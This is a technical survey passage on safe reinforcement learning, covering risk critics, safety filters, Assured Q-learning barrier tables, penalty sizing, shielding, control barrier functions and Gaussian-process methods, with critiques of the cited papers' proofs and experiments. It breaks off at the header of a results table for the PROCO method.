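Zhang and colleagues handle continuous actions by training a second network, a backup actor, to propose the lowest-scoring action in each state. The critic's discounted target uses that action's score in place of the minimum over all actions. This speeds up the calculation but makes errors in the critic more dangerous, because training pushes the backup actor toward any action that the critic mistakenly scores too low.

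To expose such mistakes, the agent sometimes follows the backup actor, which chooses the actions used in the critic's targets, and adds the results to the critic's training data. Removing these trials reduced the average safety rate from 100% to 84% in a simple test, with large differences between runs, and from 100% to 97.7% in a driving simulation.

A third network, the filter, replaces the agent's proposed action with a nearby one that the critic approves. Its training loss is

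(distance from the proposed action)² + λ × (amount by which the score exceeds the limit)

The agent then learns its task with the filter in place, using only the task reward. If the critic classifies every action as unsafe, the same loss favours actions with lower predicted harm. An ideal filter then chooses an action whose predicted harm is at most D²/λ above the lowest possible value, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For actions between −1 and 1 and λ = 100, the excess is at most 0.04.

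In the simple test, an object moved along a line, and the agent controlled its acceleration between −1 and 1. The agent had to keep the object within one unit of the centre, although the reward was highest two units away. The object needs a distance of v²/2 to stop from speed v, so the safe starts can be calculated exactly. About one in twelve random starts is too fast and too close to the edge to stop in time, and Zhang and colleagues counted 350 in 4,096.

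FAITH was safe from every start where safety was possible, and its return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the mathematically best controller. From the other starts, its average peak harm matched the best controller's. Halving the maximum λ from its chosen value left the safety rate at 99.99%, but cutting it to a quarter reduced the rate to 0.01%, because the agent crossed the boundary to gain reward. A designer therefore has to set the maximum λ high enough, and the test doesn't show how to choose it for another robot.

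In a simulation of a 29-joint humanoid walking near protected areas, the filter kept 99.95% of 4,096 trajectories safe, compared with 80.4% without a filter. The robot kept 97% of its unfiltered return. A simpler filter, which treated the robot as a point whose velocity the controller could set directly, kept 99.71% of trajectories safe, about ten fewer, with almost the same return.

When something pushed the robot at the start, FAITH was safe in 85.5% of trajectories and the best simple filter was safe in 84.5%. If the trials were independent, this gap could easily be due to chance. FAITH's return was also about 30% lower, because the robot often fell away from the protected area to avoid entering it. These falls counted as safe because only contact with the protected area was a violation.

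Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated the controller on a physical robot but did not measure failure rates. They acknowledge that the system has no formal safety guarantee because of discounting, a finite λ and learning errors. An agent that receives only d would also need another source for the signed distance.

### Using a risk critic to choose policy updates

Hao and colleagues return to risk critics, but grade each violation by its size. They convert it to a value u(s) between 0 and 1, with u(s) = 0 in states that satisfy every constraint. For a given policy, the critic F satisfies

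F(s) = u(s) + γ (1 − u(s)) E[ F(s′) ]

If u could only be 0 or 1, a first violation N steps away would again have a score of γᴺ. The exact F is zero if and only if the current policy has no chance of a violation. The implementation uses a smooth approximation that gives harmless states a small positive score, so Hao and colleagues need a positive threshold to define the safe region, which reintroduces the discounting error.

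The critic's main use here is to decide how to change the policy. One gradient gives the change in the policy's parameters that would increase reward fastest, and another gives the change that would reduce risk fastest. When the two point in opposing directions, adding them can increase risk.

For example, let the reward gradient be (10, 0) and the risk-reducing gradient be (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (9.4, 0.8), which points against the risk-reducing gradient, so a small step along it increases risk. The new method first removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other, leaving (6.4, 4.8) and (0, 0.8). It then weights these by 1/11 and 10/11 so that both contribute equally, which gives an update of about (0.58, 1.16). A small enough step in this direction increases reward and reduces risk.

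Hao and colleagues prove that this works for any such conflict if the gradients are exact and the step is small enough. When the two gradients are almost exactly opposed, the algorithm follows only the risk-reducing one. In practice the agent estimates both gradients from samples, so an individual update can still increase risk. The guarantee also covers only the average risk over starting states, so the policy can still become more dangerous in one of them.

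In an emergency-braking test, the learned boundary was close to the true stopping distance in most states, with larger errors in states the agent rarely visited. The final policy stopped in time from all 15 test states, and its cost was on average 1.05% above the optimum. Constrained policy optimisation, an older method that limits expected cost, also stopped in time, but its cost was on average 39.4% above the optimum.

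Hao and colleagues then ran four simulated navigation tasks with five random seeds each.

| Task | Episodes with a violation, new method | Return | Episodes with a violation, constrained policy optimisation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 4.9% | 23.7 | 50.2% | 22.4 |
| Car | 0.5% | 28.6 | 46.9% | 12.7 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.3% | 25.1 | 4.8% | 25.7 |
| Racing car | 4.5% | 13.9 | 26.1% | 17.7 |

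The method had the lowest violation rate of those tested on every task except the point robot, where a competing method had the lowest, at 4.8%. The improvements were large, but on two of the four tasks the trained agent still broke a constraint in almost one episode in twenty.

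## Maximising reward over the pairs that remain

Once an agent knows which pairs are unsafe, it still has to find the policy that earns the most reward using only the others. With an exact table, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with fewer actions to choose from. Castellano and colleagues use a result they call the separation principle to justify treating the two tasks separately.

### The separation principle

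Add the barrier term log(1 − d) to the discounted reward at each step, and call the expected total the constrained value of a policy π:

Q_c^π(s, a) = E[ r₁ + log(1 − d₁) + γr₂ + log(1 − d₂) + ⋯ | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

The separation principle is that this equals the ordinary reward value plus the barrier value:

Q_c^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + B^π(s, a)

The proof has two cases. If π has no chance of causing damage after (s, a), every barrier term is 0, and both sides equal Q^π(s, a). If π has some chance of causing damage, B^π(s, a) is −∞. Rewards are bounded and γ is below 1, so Q^π(s, a) is finite and both sides are −∞.

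The printed theorem has the constrained value on both sides of the equation, including the log term. That version is true but doesn't separate reward from safety. The same two cases prove the version above.

The principle applies to one policy at a time, so adding the best reward values to the best barrier values can give the wrong answer. In the three-state example with a reward of 1 for taking b in state 3, ordinary Q-learning gives (3, a) a value of 2.56, which depends on the agent taking b on the next step. The pair is safe, so its barrier value is 0 and the sum is still 2.56. But an agent that must avoid damage can only repeat a forever and earns nothing, so the correct constrained value is 0. So although the agent can learn which pairs are safe without using rewards, it needs those safety labels to learn the correct reward values.

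### Assured Q-learning

Assured Q-learning learns both tables from the same transitions. In the form that uses generative access, both start with zeros, and the agent repeats four steps:

1. Pick a pair (s, a) at random from those without a flag.
2. Sample a transition, which returns a next state s′, a reward r and a damage signal d.
3. Apply the barrier update to B(s, a).
4. Apply the ordinary Q-learning update to Q(s, a), then add B(s, a) to the result.

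Step 4 sets Q(s, a) to −∞ as soon as the pair is flagged. From then on, the maximum over actions in the Q-learning target excludes that pair, so later estimates are no longer based on the agent taking action a in state s.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters. The published pseudocode passes the old barrier table to the Q-update instead of the new one. The agent only samples unflagged pairs, so the old entry is always 0, and a newly flagged pair keeps a finite Q-value. That value never changes because the agent never samples the pair again. If Q(3, b) stayed at 1, Q(3, a) would converge to 0.9 instead of 0. Using the new table solves the problem, and the episodic version that Castellano and colleagues published in 2020 already does this.

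For safe pairs, the Q-values converge with probability one to the best values that any safe policy can achieve, under the step-size conditions described earlier for Q-learning. This is because the barrier table is complete after a finite number of samples. From then on, the updates are ordinary Q-learning on the safe pairs, and discounting gradually removes the influence of earlier Q-values. For example, if Q(3, a) had reached 2.56 before the agent flagged (3, b), it would shrink by 1% with each further try at a learning rate of 0.1, and fall below 0.01 after about 550 tries.

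The corollary that states this result contains two errors. Its equation for the limit should be

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + log(1 − d) + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

but the printed version omits r and γ, which turns it into the Bellman equation for the barrier. The corollary also bounds the expected time to flag every unsafe pair, and there it has μ, the tolerated damage rate for single actions, where ρ is meant. The corrected bound is

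(|S|²|A| / ρ) × log(|S||A| + 1)

This is the earlier bound with L + 1 replaced by |S|. Both bounds give 175 samples in the three-state example.

In the episodic form, the agent usually takes the unflagged action with the highest Q-value and occasionally tries another unflagged one. Reaching a state where every action is flagged ends the episode and counts as damage, which produces the same flag as the ordinary barrier update. The convergence proof covers only the sampling form, and its result extends to the episodic form only for pairs that the agent can keep reaching.

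### Removing actions, ending episodes and handing over control

Assured Q-learning removes flagged actions from the agent's choices. A safety filter, like the one for the humanoid robot, does much the same thing from outside the agent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone, doesn't reduce reward in the long run. The theorem also requires that training starts in safe states and that the filter doesn't change.

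Any policy that acts through the filter behaves like some safe policy, so its return cannot exceed that of the best safe policy. The filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so the best safe policy keeps its full return. An agent that learns to maximise reward behind the filter therefore achieves the best safe return, even if it has no information about the filter.

The designer has to keep the filter in place after training. Suppose a filter in the three-state example replaces b with a whenever the agent is in state 3. The agent gets the same result from either action, so it doesn't learn to prefer a and may keep choosing b. Without the filter, choosing b would take it to state 2.

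In tests on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. Their theorem assumes the agent already has a perfect filter. An agent can build one from a complete barrier table, but it will suffer some damage while learning the table. If the table is incomplete, the filter will let some unsafe actions through. A filter that blocks safe actions may reduce the best achievable return.

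A maze experiment from the 2020 paper shows why the agent should exclude flagged actions when it explores. Castellano and colleagues trained 1,000 agents with Assured Q-learning and 1,000 with ordinary Q-learning. The ordinary agents received a reward of −∞ for bumping into a wall, so both kinds could record harmful actions in their Q-tables. Both learned to reach the goal at similar speeds, but only the assured agents' collisions levelled off. The ordinary agents kept choosing random actions 10% of the time, including actions with a value of −∞. In a corridor where two of the four actions lead into a wall, that gives a 5% chance of a collision on each step.

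Ending the episode limits further harm during training, but on its own it can teach the agent to fail. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, continuing forever gives a return of −10, so an agent that cannot reach a goal does better by ending the episode immediately. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a goal two steps away and an unsafe state one step away. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent does best by entering the unsafe state, unless the reward for entering it is below −2. Assured Q-learning avoids this because it assigns a value of −∞ to the pair that ended the episode.

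A recovery policy is most useful when the agent may already be in danger, or when a neural critic can only estimate the risk. If the table is exact and the agent starts in a safe state, any unflagged action keeps it safe, so no separate policy is needed. A recovery policy that takes over early to allow for errors in the critic may block safe actions, and the agent is then no longer guaranteed the best safe return.

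### How large a penalty has to be

A designer can instead subtract a penalty from the reward whenever damage occurs and then use any standard algorithm. The penalty must be large enough to outweigh whatever the agent gains from the unsafe action, even though damage may be rare and come much later.

Suppose that an action gains 1 unit of reward immediately and causes damage with probability 0.001 ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, a penalty P deters the agent only if

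0.001 × 0.9¹⁰ × P > 1

which requires P to be above about 2,870. If the damage came 50 steps later, P would have to be about 194,000. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the two figures to about 1,110 and 1,650, but dividing the probability by ten always multiplies the required penalty by ten.

In the three-state example, if damage ends the episode, a penalty above 6.8 makes the agent stay in state 3. If (2, a) leads to state 1 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.2, the penalty has to exceed about 1,360. Doubling the reward for b doubles both thresholds, but the barrier table is the same in every case.

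A large penalty also makes learning noisy. For the action above, the discounted penalty is about 1,000 and occurs once in 1,000 tries. Suppose each try is a single update, with a target of 1 if there is no damage and −999 if there is, and another action is worth 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one damage event lowers the estimate from 1 to −99. After 44 tries without damage, the estimate is positive again and the agent prefers the unsafe action, whereas a flag would have been permanent.

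Penalties do have one advantage over flags, which is that, like failure probabilities, they still rank actions when none is safe.

### What is proved about penalties

The clearest results are for deterministic environments, where an unsafe action makes failure certain. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, assume that failure follows within H steps of entering an unsafe state, whatever the agent does. After failure, the agent receives −C on every step forever. They prove that safe actions always have higher values than unsafe ones if

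C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

where r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest possible rewards. The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action with the worst outcome of a safe one. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max for H steps before the penalties begin, and a safe action can always be followed by other safe ones that earn at least r_min each. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and H = 10, C has to exceed 1.87. The penalties from failure onwards then have a total value of 18.7 at the time of failure.

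*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for a single penalty at failure. If there is a limit on how long failure can take once it has become inevitable, some finite penalty is enough to make the optimal policies exactly those that earn the most reward without ever failing. Every larger penalty gives the same optimal policies, so in theory the penalty can't be too large, though a very large one can make exploration and numerical calculation harder in practice.

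The required penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. In one example, a robot on a shelf loses reward until it reaches the far end, but gains reward while falling off the near end. With the example's settings, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 if the fall lasts one second and about 295 if it lasts five. Penalising the first sign of inevitable failure is therefore better, where possible, than penalising the crash itself.

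The required penalty also depends on the reward function. In a simulated satellite task with γ = 0.6, Massiani and colleagues found that any positive penalty was enough when the only reward was 1 for holding the target orbit. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right distance, regardless of its speed, they needed a penalty of 111. The second reward encouraged the satellite to pass through states from which it could no longer avoid failure.

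These results don't carry over directly to random environments. Suppose that, after any unsafe action, damage occurs within H steps with probability at least p, whatever the agent does next. The same comparison of best and worst outcomes shows that a single penalty is enough if

P > (r_max − r_min) / ( (1 − γ) p γᴴ )

With p = 0.001 and the other values as before, this is about 28,700. A designer who wants to calculate a sufficient penalty in advance therefore needs a lower bound on the probability of damage. The barrier update can add flags without this bound, but deciding when to stop looking for more requires it.

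Nangue Tasse and colleagues study random environments without discounting, where the aim is to make the probability of failure as small as possible. Their penalty has a size of at least

(r_max − r_min) × D / C

where D is the longest expected time to the end of an episode under any policy, and C here is the smallest difference in risk between two policies. As in the formula above, the penalty is the largest possible gain divided by a probability. But taken literally, their definition makes C zero whenever two policies are equally safe, as when two harmless routes lead to the same goal. The formula then gives no finite penalty. The minimum presumably has to exclude such pairs of policies.

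They also claim that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, which is too strong. If the goal is one step away and the unsafe state is two steps away, and each step gives a negative reward, the agent will go to the goal even with no penalty for the unsafe state.

In practice, their agent sets the penalty to the difference between its highest and lowest value estimates, and updates it during training. This leaves out the division by C, so the penalty may be a thousand times too small if an unsafe policy is only 0.1 percentage points riskier than a safe one. In a grid with random slips, they found that larger penalties slowed learning, so a designer who doesn't know C can't avoid the problem by choosing a huge penalty.

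A different problem arises with algorithms that reward the agent for acting randomly, such as soft actor-critic, a common method for robot control. This bonus, called entropy regularisation, gives every action a positive probability, including unsafe ones. For example, if an unsafe action is worth 1 less than the only safe one and the weight on randomness is 0.1, the agent still takes the unsafe action about 4.5 times in 100,000. A larger penalty lowers this number, but never to zero.

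Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty reproduces the strict constraint exactly in this case. But when the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most probable action in each safe state is the same as under the strict constraint. A designer can therefore train with randomness and then always use the most probable action. This result also assumes a deterministic environment.

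The resulting policy may earn less than the best safe one, because the bonus leads the agent away from states with few safe actions. Massiani and colleagues regard this avoidance as an advantage. In their experiments, policies trained with a larger bonus kept further from a cliff and took longer to reach the target, but were more robust to random errors in their actions.

Penalties are not suited to enforcing a risk limit above zero. In an example from the 2021 paper, the best policy within the limit takes a risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the agent always takes the action, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the action gives the same expected return, so the algorithm won't necessarily settle on 10%. The guarantees also don't cover neural networks, because the networks generalise across states.

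### The robot navigation experiment

Castellano and colleagues tested whether a learned barrier helps an agent with a later task. They used the simulated robot described earlier, which moves at half a metre per second. Every half second, it chooses a target heading and turns gradually towards it. (The printed equation has the sign reversed, so the robot would turn away from the target.)

The researchers first trained the barrier for two million episodes, with no task or rewards. Each episode had a random start, and the robot chose at random among the unflagged actions.

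They then gave the robot a goal, a circle with a radius of half a metre, centred four metres from a fixed starting position. The reward on each step was minus the distance to the centre of the circle. Reaching the goal added 100 and a collision subtracted 100, and either one ended the episode. One agent used the learned barrier and chose only among unflagged actions, while the other used ordinary Q-learning and could take any action. Both had a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 10% chance of exploring.

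At several stages of training, the researchers recorded 100 runs of each agent, in which it always took the action with the highest Q-value. The assured agent reached the goal in all 100 runs at every stage. The ordinary agent reached it in 49 runs after 20,000 episodes and in 49 after 50,000. When both succeeded, the assured agent was usually faster, and its total rewards were generally higher and varied less.

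It is unclear what the 49% measures. The equations of motion contain no randomness and every episode starts in the same place, so a single trained agent should follow the same path each time. The 100 runs must therefore differ in some way the paper doesn't explain. They would be good evidence of a difference in reliability if they came from 100 separately trained agents, but if they came from one agent with slightly different starts, they would show the result of only one training run.

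The collision penalty may also explain part of the gap. With γ = 0.99, moving around forever at an average distance of three metres from the goal has a value of −300, while an immediate collision has a value of about −100. Until the ordinary agent learns a route to the goal, it can do better by crashing, an option the assured agent doesn't have. A larger penalty might have improved the ordinary agent's results, but the researchers report only this one.

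Castellano and colleagues conclude that knowing the barrier accelerates learning. The comparison supports this for an agent that already has the barrier, but it leaves out the two million episodes spent learning the barrier, which is 40 times the 50,000 episodes that the ordinary agent had for the task. Barrier training had about 570 random starts for each of the table's 3,528 states, whereas the ordinary agent always started from the same position. A fairer test would give both agents the same total number of episodes and also count the collisions during barrier training.

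The maze experiment is closer to such a test, because the assured agents learned safety and reward at the same time, without prior training. They had fewer collisions than the ordinary agents, but their learning curves were similar. The two experiments provide good evidence that removing flagged actions prevents repeated damage, but little evidence that learning the barrier first saves time overall.

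Prior training could still be worthwhile if the robot has many tasks in the same arena and the obstacles don't move, because the barrier doesn't depend on the goal. If it saved 50,000 episodes on each task, the savings would equal the two million episodes of prior training after 40 tasks.

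## Learning a model instead

The barrier update discards each transition after using it. An agent could instead use the transitions to build a model of the environment, then work out from the model which pairs are unsafe. In a finite environment, this takes more memory but fewer samples. In a continuous one, a model can also prevent damage during training, but only if the designer already knows a lot about the system.

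### Searching backwards from damage

If the designer knows which outcomes are possible, a program can find every unsafe pair without any samples. *Symbolic Algorithms for Qualitative Analysis of Markov Decision Processes with Büchi Objectives* (Chatterjee, Joglekar and colleagues, 2011) describes the search on a graph where the agent picks the next node at some nodes and the next node is random at others. In our setting, the agent picks at the states, the next node is random at the state-action pairs, and one extra node represents damage.

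The program starts with a set containing only the damage node. It then adds every pair with at least one possible outcome in the set, and every state whose pairs are all in the set, until there is nothing left to add. Damage has a positive probability from any node in the final set, whatever the agent does, while an agent in a state outside the set always has an action that avoids entering it. The pairs in the set are therefore exactly the unsafe ones.

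The graph for the three-state example has ten nodes and fifteen links. The program finds the five unsafe pairs in the same order as the hand classification.

The search takes time proportional to the number of links if the program keeps a count, for each state, of the pairs that are still outside the set. When a state's count reaches zero, the program adds the state and looks up the pairs that can lead to it, so it follows each link only once. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives pseudocode for a closely related search that is simpler but checks every node again in each round. For a chain of 1,000 unsafe states with one action each, this simpler search would take about 2,000 rounds.

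The search doesn't use the probabilities, which Chatterjee and colleagues point out makes it robust to errors in them. But errors about which moves are possible can change which pairs it flags. If the model left out the move from state 2 to state 1 under action a, the search would flag only three pairs, and the agent would travel between states 3 and 2 until it fell into state 1. If the model wrongly included a move from state 3 to state 2 under a, the search would flag all six pairs and leave the agent with no allowed actions.

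### Storing outcomes instead of waiting for flags

If the designer doesn't know the possible outcomes, the agent can sample them, store each new one and rerun the search. A short argument gives the number of samples the agent needs under generative access.

Every outcome has a probability of at least ρ, so each pair has at most 1/ρ outcomes and the whole table has at most |S||A|/ρ. After n tries of a pair, the chance that the agent has missed a particular outcome is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−ρn). The chance that it has missed any outcome of any pair is therefore at most (|S||A|/ρ) e^(−ρn). Setting this to δ, solving for n and multiplying by the number of pairs gives a total of

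(|S||A| / ρ) × log( |S||A| / (ρδ) )

samples, rounding n up where necessary. The lag L has disappeared from the formula, because the agent can record an outcome before it knows that the outcome is bad.

In the three-state example with δ = 0.05, this comes to 30 × log 600 ≈ 192 samples, or 32 tries of each pair. The barrier learner's bound at the same confidence was about 700. Both numbers are upper bounds, and the true difference is much smaller. If both learners sample uniformly from their unflagged pairs, direct calculation gives an average of 34 samples for the barrier learner and 25 for one that stores its transitions. A learner given every action's possible next states in advance, but not where damage occurs, would need 16, because the two damage events in state 1 would determine all the other labels.

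The figure of 192 is also higher than necessary, because the agent needs to see only one bad outcome for each unsafe pair, not every outcome. By the stopping rule described earlier, 22 tries of each pair, or 132 in all, give the same confidence.

Storage reduces the number of samples most when the lag is long. Suppose 100 states form a chain, each with one action that always leads to the next state, and the last action causes damage. The barrier learner can flag only one particular pair at any time, so it needs 100 + 99 + ⋯ + 1 = 5,050 samples on average. With storage, the average is at most 519. Storage helps little when the difficulty is a single rare outcome. If (2, a) leads to state 1 with probability 0.001 instead of 0.2, storage lowers the average only from about 3,020 samples to about 3,010.

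### Replaying transitions gives the same table

An agent can get the same saving without a separate search program by reapplying the barrier update to its stored transitions until a full pass adds no flags. This produces the same table as the backward search. Both methods start with no flags, add one only when a stored transition caused damage or led to a fully flagged state, and stop only when no stored transition justifies another. The order in which they add flags makes no difference, because adding one flag never invalidates another.

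A "model-free" agent that replays its transitions and a "model-based" agent that searches through recorded outcomes learn the same labels from the same samples. The designer is choosing between using more memory and collecting more samples. The barrier table for the simulated robot takes 28,224 bits, or about 3.5 kilobytes. With ρ = 0.2, each pair has at most five outcomes, and identifying one of 3,528 next states takes 12 bits, so a full record takes about 210 kilobytes. The agent doesn't have to store damaging transitions, since it flags their pairs immediately.

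For a table of this size, the record takes almost no extra memory. It also helps with tasks described earlier, such as undoing false alarms or calculating damage budgets as Castellano and colleagues do. The barrier update without storage makes most sense when memory is very limited or samples are very easy to obtain.

### Shields for continuous systems

In a continuous system, the designer can divide the states into cells, as for the simulated robot, and run the search on those. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) takes this kind of approach. It computes a shield from a simplified model of the environment, called an abstraction, and a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what must happen over time. The shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works.

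If the abstraction allows for everything the real system can do, and the agent starts in a safe state, no violation can occur during training. The 2017 paper describes the need for such a model as the method's main downside, but argues that it is unavoidable because there is otherwise no way to know which actions to allow. This is true if the agent must never cause damage, but if some damage is acceptable, the agent can learn the labels with the barrier update.

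An abstraction also loses precision. The simulated robot moves 25 centimetres per step through cells about 24 centimetres wide. If it drives straight along a row, each step usually takes it to the next cell, but a step that starts in the last 5% of a cell takes it two cells ahead. A valid abstraction has to allow for both possibilities on every step, so after ten steps it puts the robot anywhere from 10 to 20 cells ahead, although the robot is actually always 10 or 11 ahead. The shield may then block safe actions near a wall, but it won't allow unsafe ones.

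*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates much of the work for small grid worlds. A single command generates a model of the environment in the language of PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic systems. The software then calculates the risk of every state-action pair and hides actions that are too risky. In a grid where the agent could slip into lava, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 led to high reward early in training and few violations. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

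With a positive threshold, some violations are expected even if the model is perfect, because small risks add up. The accuracy of the model's probabilities also matters again. If the model estimates an action's risk at 0.9% when the true risk is 1.2%, the action wrongly passes a 1% threshold. These experiments avoided the problem because the model came directly from the simulated environment, but no such model is available for a physical robot.

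*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) builds the shield from a learned model instead of requiring a known one. It proves that the shield makes exploration safe once the learned model is a valid abstraction of the real system. Before then, the shield can let unsafe actions through. The shield also affects which data the agent collects, so the model may never cover the whole system. The paper argues that the shield still becomes safe in the limit if the agent eventually explores all the actions available to it and its episodes are long enough. The barrier update gives a similar assurance, since it also depends on the agent continuing to try every unflagged pair it can reach.

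### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes the safe region with a formula instead of cells. Despite the name, it is not the table B. It is a function g(s) that is zero or positive in states from which the system can stay safe, and negative elsewhere. The controller may take only actions for which

g(s′) ≥ (1 − α) g(s)

where α is between 0 and 1. If g is not negative at the start, it can never become negative. A smaller α makes the system approach the boundary more gradually.

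The car described at the start can slow down by 8 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is v²/16. We can set g to the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 100 miles an hour and 200 metres from the wall, g is about 75 metres. With α = 0.1, the car may use up at most 7.5 metres of this margin in the next step.

Castellano and colleagues note that such methods usually require knowledge of the system's dynamics or a candidate barrier function. This function must leave at least one permitted action in every safe state, which can be hard to achieve for a complicated robot. If the designer has a valid function and an exact model, the agent can learn its task without any violations.

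An error in the model can cancel this guarantee. If the brakes can slow the car by only 7 metres per second every second instead of 8, a car that starts to brake at the calculated limit of 125 metres hits the wall at about 35 miles an hour. The designer can plan for the weakest plausible brakes, but if the true figure could be as low as 4, the car has to start braking 250 metres away. Castellano and colleagues see this weakness in worst-case methods generally, which tend to perform poorly when uncertainty is large.

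### Growing a safe set with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process lets the agent reduce its uncertainty as it learns. It predicts the value of an unknown function at any point and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 everywhere before the agent has any data. After one measurement, the variance at another point is

σ² = 1 − k² / (1 + noise variance)

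where k is the assumed correlation between the function's values at the two points. With a noise variance of 0.01, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1 at the measured point and 0.48 at a point with correlation 0.88. At a point with correlation 0.14 it is still 0.99, so the measurement gives almost no information there.

An agent can use these predictions to expand a set of pairs known to be safe. It tries a new pair only if every plausible outcome is safe. The new data make predictions about nearby pairs more certain, which may let the agent add more pairs to the set. Zuo and colleagues mention earlier methods of this type that check whether the agent can both reach a state and return from it. Unlike an unfinished barrier table, an unfinished safe set is too strict, because it excludes some pairs that are safe.

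The designer has to supply an initial safe set and a rule for how strongly nearby points are correlated. In return, the agent stays safe throughout training with high probability. If the rule is wrong, the model can make false predictions with high confidence. For example, a patch of ice makes a car's braking change abruptly over a few centimetres. A Gaussian process that assumes braking changes gradually would predict normal grip on the ice from measurements taken just beside it.

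### Checking a policy against many possible models

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, applies Gaussian processes to whole policies. The designer supplies a rough model of the system and a bound on its error. The designer must also know enough to guarantee that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, for every system within that bound. The researchers argue that without prior knowledge the problem is ill-posed, because no policy can be certified as safe.

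The algorithm draws M complete functions from the Gaussian process, each describing one way the system might behave. Before every episode, it clips them to the range still consistent with the data. It then chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that meet two conditions. The expected cost must be below a tightened limit in all M versions of the system, and the policy must visit enough uncertain states and actions to provide useful data. If no policy meets both conditions, exploration stops.

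With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost in the real system stays within the limit in every episode, and exploration ends after a finite number of episodes. The final policy's return is then within ε of the best return the agent can reach through gradual, safe changes to its initial policies. If a better policy lies beyond a gap of unsafe ones, the agent may never find it.

The guarantee depends on at least one of the M functions being within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere. This has a probability of at least 1 − δ if

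M ≥ log δ / log(1 − p), with p = exp( −n (B²/2 + φ(ζ)) )

where n is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With n = 2, B = 2, φ(ζ) = 1 and δ = 0.05, M has to be about 1,200. With seven state variables it has to be about four billion. The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30.

The required tightening is also large, at ζ√n T²C/σ, where T is the number of steps in an episode, C is the largest possible cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With n = 2, T = 100, C = 1 and σ = 0.1, it is about 141,000 times ζ. To keep the tightening below 1, ζ would have to be below about seven millionths, which would make φ(ζ), and therefore M, much larger. The researchers acknowledge that the bound on M can be large and report that far fewer functions are enough in practice. The theorem shows that the approach is sound in principle, but it doesn't cover the experiments.

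In two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the algorithm stayed within its cost limit in every episode over five random seeds. A version that checked only the model's average prediction broke the limit in both tasks. This difference is good evidence that uncertainty matters when choosing a safe policy.

The researchers also tested a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to steer around tyres. Each input to the model contained 45 numbers, because it included past measurements to compensate for delays. A Gaussian process is slow with this much data because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations. The researchers therefore replaced it with five neural networks, which the theorems don't cover.

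Before the car learned online, they collected 25,000 transitions with a policy that was safe but not very good. They then ran 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The car improved on the original policy's reward and stayed within its cost limit, while the version based on average predictions had higher costs. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed minor contact with the tyres. The results are averages over three runs, so a single episode could have gone over the limit without the averages showing it.

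In further simulations, the initial data came from a policy that might have been unsafe, so violations may have occurred while that data was being collected, even if none occurred online.

### Generating the missing failures

Learning from recorded data can avoid causing damage during training, but careful operators leave few failures in the records. If a person stops a robot just before each collision, the last recorded states look safe even though a crash was about to happen. PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026), uses a learned model to predict what would have happened next.

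The method needs a set of safe transitions, a written description of the safety constraint and, optionally, up to 100 examples of violations. A large language model turns the description into a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to make the program stricter than the constraint, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe. If the program misses any of the example violations, or labels too many or too few of the recorded states as unsafe, the language model has to rewrite it.

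A group of neural networks then learns to predict the next state. Starting from recorded states, PROCO simulates a few steps ahead with some random variation in the actions, and keeps only the simulated trajectories that include a violation. It uses these to train a reachability critic like the one described earlier. When the networks' predictions differ, the critic uses the most dangerous one. The policy learns only from the original data, guided by the critic's scores.

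Model errors build up with each simulated step, which is why the stricter labels help. Suppose violations have a value of 1 and safe states a value of −1, and that failure is certain after t steps. The critic's score for the starting state is then at least

2γᵗ − 1 − 2γᵗ t δ

where δ here is the model's error per step. With γ = 0.99, the bound is positive for a failure ten steps away if δ is below about 4.5%, but for a failure 50 steps away δ must be below about 0.35%. Labelling states near a violation as unsafe reduces t and so leaves more room for error.

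This calculation measures δ by total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and modeled probabilities of any event. The printed theorem uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can be much smaller for the same error. If the true probability of an event is 50% and the model's is 55%, the total variation distance is 0.05 but the divergence is only 0.005. The printed theorem can therefore make a model look more accurate than it is.

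Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning from recorded data and tested them on 17 simulated robot tasks. They removed all violations from the training data and set aside 100 per task to check the labelling program. The results are averages over three seeds and 20 test episodes.

| Base method | Average cost, alone → with PROCO | Tasks rated safe, alone → with PROCO | Average reward, alone → with PROCO |
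|---|---|---|---|
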